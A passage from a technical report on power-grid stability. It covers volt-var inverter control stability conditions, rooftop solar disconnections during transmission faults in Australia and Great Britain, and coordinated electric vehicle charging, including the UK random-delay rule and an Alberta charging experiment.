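*Distributed Volt/VAr Control by PV Inverters* (Jahangiri and Aliprantis, 2013) analysed these oscillations. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (Zhou, Farivar and colleagues, 2018) extended *Equilibrium and Dynamics of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Systems* (Farivar, Chen and Low, 2013). The 2018 paper proves convergence for any falling curve, with or without a deadband, and measures X by its largest singular value instead of its row sums. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (Russell, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest eigenvalue, which gives the loosest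 possible condition for straight-line curves.

These versions can disagree near the limit. Keeping each inverter's slope below the inverse of its row sum in X is sufficient for stability, although Murzakhanov and colleagues argue otherwise. Their example with two inverters fails the singular-value test, with a result of about 1.014, but its largest eigenvalue is just below 1, so the voltages converge.

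Zhou and colleagues simulated a Southern California Edison feeder with five solar plants, using the full power-flow equations. The voltages settled with slopes of up to 26 Mvar per unit of voltage and oscillated at 27. With the published line data, the row-sum condition allows slopes up to 25.6, all within the range that settled. The eigenvalue condition allows slopes up to 27.4, including the 27 that oscillated, probably because the linear model ignores losses. The default curve would give these plants slopes of 7.3 to 22, which meet both conditions.

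### Why poor records matter less here

The constant c cancels when we compare two sets of voltages, so the proof needs no information about demand, sunshine or the transformer setting. Every reactance enters the condition with a plus sign, so if the condition holds with overestimated reactances, it also holds with the true ones. An operator with poor records can treat every inverter as if it were at the far end of the line. If S is the total rating of the inverters and x the highest reactance between any of them and the source, the condition becomes

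7.3 × S × x / V² < 1

This allows 144 kVA of inverters on a 230-volt street with 0.05 ohm of reactance, and 8.25 MVA on an 11,000-volt feeder with 2 ohms. The loop gains of the street and the feeder above it add up, so their sum has to stay below 1.

In the earlier example of three solar homes, wrong phase records invalidated a voltage certificate. The three 5 kVA inverters total only 15 kVA, which is far below the stability limit whichever phases they are on.

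The bound still has to be a true upper bound, and it fails if the operator doesn't know about some inverters or switches the feeder to a longer supply route. Purcell, Wold and colleagues, in *Inverter-Based Resource (IBR), Oscillations, and Grid Reliability*, describe a solar plant on Dominion Energy's transmission system in Virginia that had worked normally while lines supplied it from both sides. In 2021, switching left it supplied from one side only, and its voltage oscillated for seven minutes. Engineers fixed the problem by making the controller respond less strongly.

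### Smoothing the response

An inverter can also move only part of the way towards its curve at each step:

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)qₜ + γf(vₜ)

where f is the volt-var curve and γ is the fraction of the gap that it closes. Zhou and colleagues prove that this converges if

γ < 2 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes times reactances. For inverters at a single point, λ is the combined loop gain. The 35 inverters that oscillated have λ = 1.21, so any γ below 0.90 stabilises them. With γ = 0.45, they take the voltage from 249 to 241.5 volts in one step, close to the resting point of 241.1.

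Real inverters already do some smoothing. The standard specifies an open-loop response time, which *Mapping to IEEE Std 1547-2018* defines as the time an inverter takes to get 90% of the way to a new reactive power target. If this time is five seconds and the inverter updates once a second, γ is about 0.37, and the example line can take 127 inverters instead of 28. If each voltage reading is also one second old, the condition tightens to γλ < 1, and the limit falls to 78 inverters.

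Smoothing permits steeper curves, which correct the voltage better, but it does not move the resting point for a given curve. At a single point, the curve divides the excess above the deadband by 1 + λ. In the example with 20 inverters, this cuts an excess of 14.4 volts to 8.5. Without smoothing, λ must stay below 1, so more than half the excess always remains. Zhou and colleagues call this conflict between stability and accuracy a fundamental limitation of unsmoothed control.

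Heavy smoothing makes an inverter respond slowly where inverters have little effect on one another. With γ = 0.05, such an inverter takes 45 steps to complete 90% of its response, and the voltage could be outside its limits for much of that time.

Russell and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model of a real Vermont feeder with 1,072 nodes and 30 solar sites. They first chose the best slopes that were stable without smoothing. The voltages took an average of 389 steps to settle, because these slopes were at the edge of stability. At one step a second, that is more than six minutes, and the clouds may have changed by then. When they made the slopes 10% steeper, the voltage swings grew until they exceeded the physical limits of the network. With γ = 0.05 and slopes 25 times steeper, the voltages settled in 9.4 steps on average and generally ended closer to nominal. The simulation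 assumed that inverters never run out of reactive power, so real ones would gain less from steeper slopes.

### Designed and learned curves

An operator can also give each inverter its own curve. Murzakhanov and colleagues choose each inverter's reference voltage, deadband, slope and maximum reactive power to keep voltages close to nominal over the next two hours. The curves must meet the standard and keep the loop gain at or below 1 − ε, where ε is a stability margin. On a test feeder with 141 nodes and 30 solar plants, the calculation took about a minute. Raising the margin from 0.01 to 0.9 reduced the settling time from eight or nine steps to two or three, but left the voltages further from nominal.

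The default curve also kept voltages acceptable in that test, though the customised curves kept them closer to nominal. With thirty 1 MW plants towards the ends of the feeder, the default curve failed the stability condition. The voltages might still settle without oscillating, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Customised curves depend on good forecasts. Curves that Murzakhanov and colleagues designed for the early afternoon performed poorly between 7 and 8 p.m., so the operator would have to send new ones throughout the day. A missed update could leave voltages outside their limits, but it would not make the control unstable if every mixture of old and new curves satisfies the stability condition.

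The proof does not require the curve to be made of straight lines, so a neural network can replace it if the network's output never rises as voltage increases and its slope has a known maximum. A network with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions has an output that never falls as voltage increases, so reversing the sign of that output meets the first condition. Capping the weights limits the slope. A verifier can check these properties without examining the training data, and the stability guarantee holds even if the network has learned a poor curve.

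*Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) combines learned functions with the smoothed update. The functions imitate the solutions of an optimal power flow problem, so each inverter uses its own voltage to approximate the setting a central controller would have given it. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) extends stability guarantees to controllers that exchange data over any communication layout, and identifies the falling curve as the key property in earlier proofs. A later section covers learning for whole fleets of devices.

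### Evidence from laboratories and the field

Laboratory tests suggest that ordinary inverters with ordinary settings rarely oscillate. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory connected real inverters to a simulated network. *Evaluation of Multiple Inverter Volt-VAR Control Interactions with Realistic Grid Impedances* reported possible harmful interactions in pure simulations but none in limited hardware tests. A later paper, *Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Multiple Photovoltaic Inverters' Volt-Var Control*, reported interactions in extreme cases with very steep slopes, fast responses and long delays.

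Larger solar plants have oscillated in service. EPRI's *Field Performance Assessment of Advanced Grid Support Functions Implemented via Plant Controllers* (2020) reports tests at five 1 MW plants in Massachusetts, where a central controller sent each plant's inverters a new reactive power command every five seconds. At two sites, volt-var control made the voltage on the low-voltage side oscillate by about 3%, which would be about 7 volts on a 230-volt supply. Engineers stopped the oscillation by limiting changes in reactive power to less than 1% per second.

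The control at these sites looked normal in one-minute averages, and the swings were visible only in the original 12-second readings. The half-hourly voltage averages from British smart meters would hide the swings completely.

Slow control loops and late data appear in other cases too. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* attributes swings with a ten-second period partly to the communication delay between the plant controller and the inverters. It also finds that reactive power affects the voltage more when a plant is exporting heavily, so a controller that is stable in the morning may be unstable at noon. Fan and Miao describe a wind plant that oscillated about once every 100 seconds because a faulty meter delivered its data late.

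A 2024 incident on Dominion's system resembles the example with 35 inverters. Purcell and colleagues found that six solar plants and a conventional generator were all correcting the same voltage. Engineers had tuned each plant's controller separately, assuming the network was in its normal arrangement. Customers reported flickering lights, and the cause was hard to identify because each controller was following its settings.

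One manufacturer advised Dominion to reduce the controllers' gain, which is how strongly they respond. Purcell and colleagues regard this as a stopgap, because each new plant or change in the network would require further tuning. Slides published by NASPI (2025) describe another solar plant on Dominion's system that became stable but sluggish after a very large cut in gain. The model engineers had used to study that plant had not reproduced the original problem because it included no time delay.

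### What can invalidate the guarantee

Voltages in a stable network settle, but they may settle outside the legal range. In one hour of the Vermont simulation, the worst voltage was 6.5% from nominal, beyond the American limit of 5%. The nearest inverters were too far away to correct it, and adding one at the problem node reduced the deviation to 4.0%. In Massachusetts, volt-var control halved the voltage changes from passing clouds at one site but could not bring the voltage fully into the deadband, mainly because the plants ran out of reactive power. Although an inverter at its limit cannot contribute to an oscillation, it also cannot correct the voltage any further.

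The derivation covers only reactive power, but volt-watt control adds a second loop that acts through the line's resistance. If the volt-watt curve cuts output from 100% of the rating at 1.06 p.u. to 20% at 1.10 p.u., its slope is 20. On the example line, which has 0.075 ohm of resistance, each inverter then has a volt-watt loop gain of 0.14. Its volt-var response adds 0.035 between 1.06 and 1.08 p.u. Without smoothing, the proof then covers only five inverters on very sunny days, instead of 28.

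*Smart Inverters Functionalities and their Impacts on Distribution Feeders* (2020) cites a 2015 paper on a stability vulnerability between the two functions. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* that the effects of mixing control modes on one network remain largely unexamined. Krishnan tests volt-var, volt-watt and fixed-power-factor inverters together in a real-time simulation of a low-voltage network.

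**Unbalance.** Zhou, Murzakhanov, Russell and their colleagues model a single phase. On a three-phase street, X also has entries for the coupling between phases, some of them negative. The proof still works in a linear model if we replace every entry of X with its absolute value, but the bound can be much larger. If the neutral has 0.1 ohm of resistance, an inverter on another phase can affect the voltage as much as one on the same phase would through 0.087 ohm of reactance. An operator who doesn't know which phase each inverter is on would have to use 0.087 ohm instead of 0.05, which lowers the limit from 28 inverters to 16.

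*Computationally Efficient Spline-Based Modeling of DER Dynamics for Voltage Stability* (2025) notes that real inverters do not follow the standard's straight lines exactly. The proof still holds if α is the steepest slope that the inverter actually produces, which a manufacturer would have to measure. A thesis by Gloria (2025) models slopes, deadbands and saturation together and calculates the range of voltages that the network could reach. This range could also show how far the voltage might swing before it settles. The convergence proof does not guarantee that the voltage stays within legal limits during that time.

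The standard's permitted ranges allow the curve to go from zero to full reactive power over a 2% change in voltage. That slope of 22 is three times the default, and ten inverters with this setting would reach the limit on the example line. *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022) simulates a network where some inverters have received unstable curves. The others detect the oscillation and add an offset to their voltage readings, which moves the network's voltage until the misconfigured inverters reach a flatter part of their curves. This requires no model of the network, but it acts only after an oscillation has begun. To prevent one, an operator has to know which settings installers used, and Australian audits have checked this.

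When an aggregator changes the real power of a few inverters, volt-var control changes the reactive power of every inverter. An envelope that treats reactive power as fixed therefore misrepresents how the feeder will respond. *Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (2026) includes the volt-var response in the feeder equations before calculating how much flexibility the network has, so its results depend on the installed settings as well as on the wiring.

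## Australia: rooftop solar that disconnects during transmission faults

Volt-var control adjusts an inverter's reactive power gradually. A separate protection function disconnects the inverter from the network if the voltage or frequency moves too far from normal. A short circuit on a transmission line can trigger this protection in a large share of a state's inverters at almost the same moment, without a command. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) then has to replace the lost power within seconds to stop the system's frequency from falling.

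Transmission operators hold enough reserve to cover the contingency size, the largest sudden loss they must be able to withstand. If a power station fails, the loss equals its output, but how much rooftop solar disconnects during a fault depends on settings inside millions of inverters that AEMO does not own and mostly cannot see.

### How a distant fault reaches a rooftop

When a transmission line touches the ground or another line, the voltage at that point falls almost to zero, and large currents flow towards it from generators across the system. These currents lower the voltage along their whole route. If a substation has reactance X₁ between it and the generators and X₂ between it and the fault, its per-unit voltage during the fault is approximately

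V = X₂ / (X₁ + X₂)

If X₂ is twice X₁, the voltage falls to 0.67 p.u. Transformers pass the dip on in proportion, so homes below that substation receive about 153 volts instead of 230. Substations further from the fault have a larger X₂ and a smaller dip.

Circuit breakers soon disconnect the faulty line. AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021) gives 0.1 to 0.3 seconds (5 to 15 cycles of the alternating current) as the typical duration of a transmission fault. Some inverters react faster. In laboratory tests with a deep voltage dip, every inverter that disconnected did so within 0.1 seconds.

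A fault also shifts the timing of the voltage wave, which engineers call a phase angle jump. An inverter that calculates frequency from the length of each cycle can register this shift as a change in frequency. At 50 Hz a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and a jump of 30 degrees can lengthen one cycle by 1.7 milliseconds. An inverter that measured only that cycle would calculate a frequency of 46 Hz, low enough to trip its under-frequency protection, although the real frequency had hardly changed.

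Disconnecting used to be the cautious choice, because an inverter that keeps running could energise a line that repair crews believe is dead. Disconnecting did little harm while solar was rare. But the voltage recovers within a fraction of a second after a transmission fault, while a tripped inverter has to wait at least a minute before reconnecting. Under the standard that Australia adopted in 2015, the inverter should then take six minutes to return to full output.

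### Solar lost minus load lost

A voltage dip also switches off some of the customers' own equipment, which reduces demand. The effect on the system is therefore

net contingency = solar lost − load lost

If the result is positive, the system is short of power and the frequency falls. If it is negative, there is a surplus and the frequency rises, unless a power station has also tripped.

AEMO estimated both terms from high-speed measurements on feeders in south-east Queensland. On one residential feeder, a dip to 0.75 p.u. disconnected around 12% of the solar, and a dip to 0.7 p.u. disconnected around 3% of the load. The table applies these two percentages to a feeder whose homes are using 10 MW.

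| Solar output | Solar lost | Load lost | Net contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 0.24 MW | 0.30 MW | −0.06 MW |
| 2.5 MW | 0.30 MW | 0.30 MW | 0 |
| 6 MW | 0.72 MW | 0.30 MW | +0.42 MW |

The same fault therefore causes a small surplus on a dull day and a shortage on a bright one. The balance also depends on whether customers are residential or commercial. A voltage dip to 0.5 p.u. disconnected about 8% of the load on the residential feeder but 40% on a commercial one, where 25% was still off five seconds later. AEMO warns that these few feeders may not represent the rest of the country.

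### Laboratory tests and monitored homes

For the 2021 report, the University of New South Wales tested 27 popular inverters from 11 manufacturers. It set 20 to the 2015 standard and nine to the 2005 standard, testing two models both ways. The table shows how many stayed connected and kept up their output.

| Disturbance | 2005 standard | 2015 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage of 50 volts for 0.1 seconds | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
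| Phase angle jump of 15 degrees | 9 of 9 | 14 of 20 |
| Phase angle jump of 90 degrees | 4 of 9 | 4 of 20 |
| Frequency changing by 1 Hz per second | 8 of 9 | 17 of 20 |

Inverters on the newer standard did better in the voltage dip but worse in the phase jumps. Some reported an under-frequency trip even though the laboratory had disturbed only the voltage waveform, which fits the mistaken measurement described above.

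AEMO also obtained data from monitored homes for 15 voltage disturbances between 2017 and 2020, with samples of 224 to 4,179 solar systems. It counted a system as disconnected if its output fell by more than 95%. The worst case followed a series of faults at Torrens Island, near Adelaide, in March 2017. About 41% of South Australia's sampled systems disconnected, and five generating units supplying 610 MW tripped too.

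Systems closer to a fault were clearly more likely to disconnect. When equipment at a substation in Queensland exploded in 2019, around 25% of systems within 50 km disconnected, compared with 16% across the state. A 2018 fault in New South Wales disconnected many nearby systems but only a small share of the state's total, because the nearest large city was 280 km away. The contingency size therefore depends on both the fault's location and how much solar is running. The data from the homes showed no clear difference between the two standards.

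The 2015 standard also requires inverters to reduce their output when the frequency is too high. During real events, 30 to 50% of the sampled systems on that standard did not do so, and 15 to 40% did not follow the six-minute ramp after reconnecting. Yet most inverters did both correctly in laboratory tests. When tested with a sudden jump in frequency, which is harsher than the official test, 12 of 20 inverters reduced their output and the other eight disconnected.

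One reason for this gap is that the laboratory configured every inverter correctly, while installers choose the settings in the field. Of the 794 installed inverters whose settings inspectors from the Clean Energy Regulator, a government agency, could read, about 37% were wrongly configured for voltage control. AEMO also suspected that the way inverters measure voltage and frequency contributed, since real disturbances are messier than laboratory signals. A bench-test certificate therefore applies to a correctly configured product under the tested conditions, and is little help in predicting what share of installed inverters will behave the same way.

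### A better standard, set wrongly

These findings led to a new standard, AS/NZS 4777.2:2020, with tests for voltage dips, phase jumps and rapid changes in frequency. It became mandatory for new installations on 18 December 2021, according to AEMO's *Compliance of DER with Technical Settings*. But an inverter that can meet the new standard does so only if the installer selects that standard from a menu, and many menus still offered old and foreign standards.

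In early 2022, installers set 37% of new systems correctly, according to AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023). A year later they set 75 to 80% correctly, and most of the rest used the 2015 settings. The improvement came mainly from manufacturers that removed the old options, moved them to the bottom of the menu or made the correct one the default. Manufacturers that relied on training installers saw less improvement.

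AEMO (2025) estimates the share at 80 to 90% for systems installed in early 2024. The range comes from three ways of checking, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence for early 2024 | Set correctly | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settings reported by manufacturers | 94% | Covers about 65% of new systems, all connected to the internet |
| Volt-var response in smart meter data, four network operators | 72 to 92% | Tests voltage control, not ride-through |
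| Physical inspections | 92% | Inspectors could read the settings at only 40% of sites |

The inspections are much weaker evidence than the 92% suggests. If inspectors could read the settings at 40% of sites and 92% of those were correct, they confirmed correct settings at 37% of all sites and wrong settings at 3%. Without assumptions about the sites they could not read, the true share of sites with correct settings could be anywhere from 37% to 97%. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than the result of any single method.

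Independent checks matter because an inverter set to the correct standard can still behave incorrectly. One manufacturer reported almost 100% compliance in the 2023 data, but network operators found the required volt-var response in fewer than 5% of its inverters. The manufacturer had left that function off by default, even under the correct standard. AEMO also reports that several of 21 inverters set to the 2020 standard failed ride-through tests in the laboratory. The researchers traced this partly to different interpretations of the test requirements, so a product can pass at one laboratory and fail at another.

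Since 23 August 2025, manufacturers have had to label the old settings as obsolete. AEMO still wants clear rules on who monitors the settings and who corrects them. A network operator can disconnect a household whose inverter has the wrong settings, but that penalises the customer for someone else's mistake.

Small systems seem to have improved. During two disturbances in South Australia in March 2024, none of the sampled systems below 30 kW installed since April 2023 tripped, compared with 8 to 16% of older ones. AEMO cautions that the samples were small. Systems between 30 and 100 kW, typically on business roofs, tripped up to 20 times as often as smaller ones in some events and showed no visible improvement under the new standard.

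### The Victorian fault of 13 February 2024

On a windy afternoon in February 2024, six transmission towers west of Melbourne collapsed and both 500,000-volt lines between Moorabool and Sydenham tripped. Circuit breakers normally reconnect a line automatically, because most faults are brief. This time they reconnected lines that were lying on the ground, and each reconnection caused another short circuit. Voltages in Victoria fell as low as 63% of nominal (0.63 p.u.).

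AEMO's final report, which WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024* (2025) quotes, estimates that the dips disconnected 424 MW of distributed solar and 1,294 MW of load. The net contingency was

424 − 1,294 = −870 MW

The drop in demand was three times the loss of solar. If about three times as much solar had been running and the same share had tripped, the two would have cancelled out. With still more solar, the disconnections would have added to a shortage.

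Supply was already seriously short because 2,507 MW of generation also tripped. Most of this was at Loy Yang A, a coal station where the voltage dips made the conveyors restart, which slowed the supply of coal to the boilers. If all the disconnected load had stayed off, the shortfall would have been about 2,507 − 870 = 1,637 MW. The actual balance changed from second to second because the coal units took about a minute to shut down after the last dip. AEMO concluded that the station had complied with its performance standards, so even a large, closely regulated power station can have a weakness that its standards do not cover.

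Ibrahim, Mendonca Severiano and colleagues (2026), in *High tripping rates in solar PV systems >30 kVA*, examined five-minute output readings from that afternoon for solar systems at 165 sites in Victoria. They counted a system as tripped if its output fell to zero in either of the two readings after the fault. By that measure, 41 of the 105 systems above 30 kVA tripped (39%), but only one of the 60 smaller ones did.

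Ibrahim and colleagues describe a large system as nearly 40 times more likely to trip. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number that tripped divided by the number that did not:

(41 / 64) / (1 / 59) = 38

The ratio of probabilities is 39% to 1.7%, or about 23. Even that is probably too high. In one-minute data for the same event, which Ibrahim and colleagues also list, 40% of large systems disconnected and 8 to 16% of small ones, a ratio of between 2.5 and 5.

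The five-minute readings probably missed many brief trips. An inverter that disconnects and reconnects after a minute or two can still report some output for the interval, so the method counts it as having stayed on. If small systems tend to reconnect sooner, the method understates their trips more. Large systems trip more often in both sets of data, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how often the equipment records output.

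### Why the newer standard did not help large systems

Of the large systems installed under the 2020 standard, 54% tripped, compared with 24% of those installed under the 2015 standard. Ibrahim and colleagues do not conclude that the new standard made tripping more likely. They inferred each system's standard from its installation date instead of reading its settings, and 26 of the 165 sites had no reliable date. Their overall test gave a p-value of 0.016, below their threshold of 0.05, but no individual standard had a significant effect.

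The mix of brands may explain some of the difference. One brand accounted for 45 of the large systems, and 29 of those tripped (64%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%). If that brand sold particularly well after 2020, the newer group would trip more often regardless of what the standard required.

Distance from the fault did not help predict which systems tripped, unlike in AEMO's earlier events. Voltage had fallen across much of Victoria, so being far from the line may have offered little protection.

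A more likely cause is a separate relay called an interface protection device. Solar systems above 30 kVA needed one in addition to the protection inside their inverters until a 2024 revision raised the threshold to 200 kVA. If the relay disconnects the site, the inverters lose their grid supply even if they would have stayed connected through the fault. The 2020 inverter standard cannot prevent this because it does not apply to the relay.

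But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Ibrahim and colleagues had relay settings for only 13 sites, six of which tripped. Two sites had the same relay model with identical settings, yet only one tripped. The relays' under-voltage protection had a delay of at least one second, much longer than a typical transmission fault, so under-voltage protection alone is unlikely to explain the trips.

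Fault logs could show what triggered each trip, but only one of the five inverter brands supplied complete logs with timestamps. Many of that brand's inverters recorded a brief overvoltage within a second of the event and a loss of supply one to three seconds later. This suggests that a voltage spike tripped some inverters, and that a standard covering only dips would not have kept them connected. Thirteen sites logged the loss of supply with a timestamp almost exactly an hour early, probably because nobody had adjusted their clocks for daylight saving.

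The Victorian event was also the only one of the six studied with enough recorded trips for a detailed analysis. The results may not apply to faults in other states or to different sequences of dips and spikes.

AEMO is now writing guidance for systems between 200 kW and 5 MW, which neither the household inverter standard nor the rules for large generators cover. AEMO's *Technical Requirements for sub 5 MW DER Connections* explains that distribution operators would apply the guidance through their own connection rules. Checking relays at commercial sites should prevent more disconnection per visit than checking homes, because each commercial site has more capacity and is more likely to trip.

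### Great Britain in August 2019

British distributed generators caused a similar problem on 9 August 2019, though mainly in response to changes in frequency and phase rather than low voltage. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and an offshore wind farm and part of a gas power station tripped almost at once. The system operator held about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it had planned for.

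Many small generators had loss-of-mains protection, which is meant to detect when part of the network has separated from the rest. It responds to a sudden phase jump, called a vector shift, or to a rapid change in frequency. In this event it disconnected generators that were not separated from the grid. The lightning strike caused a vector shift, which tripped about 150 MW. The loss of the large generators then made the frequency fall faster than 0.125 Hz per second, the limit on many older relays, and about 350 MW more disconnected.

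When another unit at the gas-fired power station tripped, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. Ofgem's investigation later put the total loss of distributed generation at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 MW. The operator had first estimated about 500 MW, and had not known how large a loss it was protecting the system against.

A programme that began later in 2019 paid owners to change the settings. It raised the limit on the rate of change of frequency eightfold, to 1 Hz per second, and removed vector shift protection. The limit must now be exceeded for half a second before the relay trips, so a momentary disturbance doesn't trip it. Owners had until September 2022 to comply.

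The programme dealt mainly with commercial sites, where an engineer could visit and adjust a relay. Australia has many more small systems, and AEMO judged in 2021 that retrofitting them would probably be too expensive. It expects the number of vulnerable systems to fall as owners replace old inverters, which it assumes they do after ten years.

### Modelling a fleet that nobody can inspect

AEMO groups inverters by age and size instead of simulating each one, and estimates what share of each group will disconnect at a given voltage or frequency. For inverters on the 2005 standard, the frequency estimates come from a survey in which manufacturers covering 45% of capacity reported their trip settings. AEMO assumes that the rest behave the same way, and that inverters on the 2015 standard disconnect half as often.

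These assumptions gained some support in August 2018, when the frequency in New South Wales and Victoria fell to 48.96 Hz. About 13% of inverters on the 2005 standard disconnected, within the range the survey implied. The model predicted that 8% of those on the 2015 standard would disconnect, and between 4 and 6% did. Such deep falls in frequency are rare, so AEMO has few other events to test the model against.

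By August 2025, AEMO considered it reasonable to assume that solar systems below 30 kW ride through faults if installed since April 2023, and that older ones ride through poorly. It expected only half the capacity between 30 kW and 5 MW to ride through, but had not yet added that assumption to its main simulation model, partly because the effect would be small compared with the model's existing error of about 30% either way in the amount of solar that disconnects.

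An error of that size affects how much reserve AEMO needs. Suppose a fault trips a 600 MW power station, and the model predicts that the fault will also disconnect 400 MW of solar and 100 MW of load. The predicted shortage is 600 + 400 − 100 = 900 MW. If the solar loss could be 30% higher, the shortage could reach 1,020 MW, so AEMO has to hold another 120 MW of reserve or limit the power station's output beforehand.

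To guard against a shortage, the operator should assume that a lot of solar and little load will disconnect, but to guard against a surplus it should assume the opposite. A verifier therefore needs upper and lower bounds on both quantities, not just a best estimate of the net contingency. The verifier also needs to know how much solar is running. In February 2024, AEMO's estimates of rooftop output were half-hourly and arrived late, so they could be very inaccurate when the weather changed quickly.

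### Why a shared setting makes failures correlated

This guarantee is in one respect easier to give than a voltage guarantee for a street, because a transmission operator needs only an upper bound on the total generation lost. On a street, a single badly set inverter can push its neighbours over the voltage limit. If inverters failed independently, the total loss of generation would be very predictable.

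Suppose 100,000 inverters each produce 5 kW, and each has a 10% chance of tripping during a fault. If the trips are independent, the loss will almost always be between 49 and 51 MW. If all the inverters have the same trip threshold and one fault in ten crosses it, that fault disconnects all 500 MW and the other nine disconnect nothing. The average loss is 50 MW in both cases, but the operator needs ten times as much reserve in the second.

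The real fleet lies between these extremes. In AEMO's survey, about 12% of the capacity on the 2005 standard was set to trip at exactly 49 Hz after 0.06 seconds. Emergency relays also start disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, to stop the frequency from falling further. Solar that trips at that moment offsets part of the reduction in demand, so more customers may lose power.

A common standard can increase or reduce this correlation. If it requires every inverter to ride through a wide range of disturbances, ordinary faults will disconnect very few. But a disturbance outside that range, or of a type the standard omits, may trip most of the fleet at once. Staggered trip thresholds would make the loss more gradual, as long as even the most sensitive inverters could ride through ordinary faults.

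Manufacturers' software creates the same kind of dependence. After AEMO found that one manufacturer's inverters disconnected unusually often when the frequency changed, the company decided to correct them with a firmware update. However, AEMO also reports that some updates fundamentally changed how installed inverters behaved, including one revealed by a network operator's volt-var measurements. A laboratory certificate for the old software does not cover the new version, which may reach thousands of homes before anyone has tested it in a real fault.

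## Electric vehicle chargers and restored feeders: when devices act together

Devices that draw power can also act together, as inverters do when a transmission fault trips them. Local networks depend on this being rare. A street transformer can supply only a fraction of what its customers could switch on at once. This is usually enough because people cook, wash and charge their cars at different times, which engineers call load diversity.

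### How much capacity diversity saves

If 100 homes each have a 7 kW car charger, the chargers could draw 700 kW together. Suppose that at the busiest time of the evening each charger has a 15% chance of running, whatever the others are doing. On average 15 chargers run and draw 105 kW, and the chance that more than 30 run is about one in 25,000. A planner could therefore allow 210 kW for them, or 30% of the 700 kW total.

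Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a rule for sizing transformers that Boiteux and Stasi proposed in 1964:

capacity = Σᵢ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ)

Here q̄ᵢ is a customer's average demand at peak time, σᵢ is how much that demand varies, Kᵢ is how closely the variations coincide with those of the whole group, and λ is a safety margin. In the example, q̄ is 1.05 kW and σ is 2.5 kW. With λ = 3, the capacity is 180 kW if the chargers run independently (K = 0.1) and 480 kW if K rises to 0.5, although no household uses more electricity.

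K can rise in several ways:

- **A shared signal.** A price change or an aggregator's command reaches many homes at once.
- **A shared clock.** Owners set their chargers to start when the cheap rate begins, so the chargers start together without receiving any message.
- **Recovery after an outage.** Devices that would have run at different times all need power when the supply returns.

### Great Britain's random delay

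The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their charging rate. The charger sets a new delay each time, to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

The owner can cancel the delay each time it occurs. The delay does not apply if something else, such as an aggregator's platform, has already added an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing certain response services to the grid, presumably because those services have to be immediate. The rule covers private charge points sold for homes and workplaces since 30 June 2022, according to the UK government's guidance for sellers. Older chargers and public ones are exempt.

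The same regulations make the delay more necessary by requiring new chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. If most manufacturers set the default to begin at 10 p.m., most chargers left on that setting would start at the same moment without the delay.

If 10,000 chargers of 7 kW start together, demand jumps by 70 MW, which affects the system's frequency as much as suddenly losing a 70 MW power station. With the random delay, about 1,000 chargers start each minute, so demand rises by 7 MW a minute and generators have time to respond. The delay also spreads out the drop in demand when a period of cheap electricity ends.

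The delay helps less as the number of chargers grows. About 143,000 chargers starting together would use up the 1,000 MW of fast reserve that the British system operator held in August 2019. Even with the delay, a million chargers would add 700 MW of demand a minute. Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation, finds that randomisation makes steps in demand less abrupt, but that price-driven demand could still cause rapid ramps of several gigawatts. *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging*, from the national system operator NESO, warns of large steps in demand because market prices change every half-hour.

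Few published studies seem to have measured how much the delay has helped, so the case for it rests mainly on calculations like these. The network companies are already considering replacements for it. In a problem statement, the Energy Networks Association warns that price signals create a "cliff edge", and that many households overriding a command at the same time would create a new problem.

The UK government has consulted on moving the requirement into wider rules for smart appliances, which would also cover electric heating and home batteries. Wherever many devices might act at once, a risk known as herding, these devices would have to deliver, in aggregate, a random delay of up to ten minutes. Citizens Advice responded that people need a clear explanation of how delays and overrides work to trust the technology. Firms that control household devices will also need a licence, under regulations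 that Ofgem expects by March 2027, according to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*.

### Why the local peak remains

A random delay staggers the chargers' start times by only a few minutes, but charging lasts for hours. Suppose 100 homes on one transformer each need 21 kWh, which takes three hours at 7 kW, and their cheap rate starts at midnight. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, all 100 chargers are running by 12:10 a.m., and they draw 700 kW together until 3 a.m. With a delay of up to 30 minutes, they would still all run together for two and a half hours.

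If the start times are spread evenly over W hours and each car charges for D hours, the share of chargers running at the peak is about D / W, or all of them if W is less than D. To finish by 8 a.m., the last car has to start by 5 a.m., so W can be at most five hours. With a five-hour spread, about 60% of the chargers run at the peak, drawing 420 kW. A controller that can pause and rotate the chargers can lower the peak to 266 kW, because fitting 300 charger-hours into eight hours requires only 38 chargers running at once.

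### The Alberta experiment

Bailey, Brown, Myers, Shaffer and Wolak compared the two approaches in a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. They recorded normal charging from April 2023, then randomly assigned the cars to three groups for July to December.

- The control group (62 cars) stayed on a flat rate.
- The time-of-use group (70 cars) earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.
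- The managed group (70 cars) earned the same amount for charging at home at any time, but let an app schedule it. Owners entered the charge they wanted and when they planned to leave.

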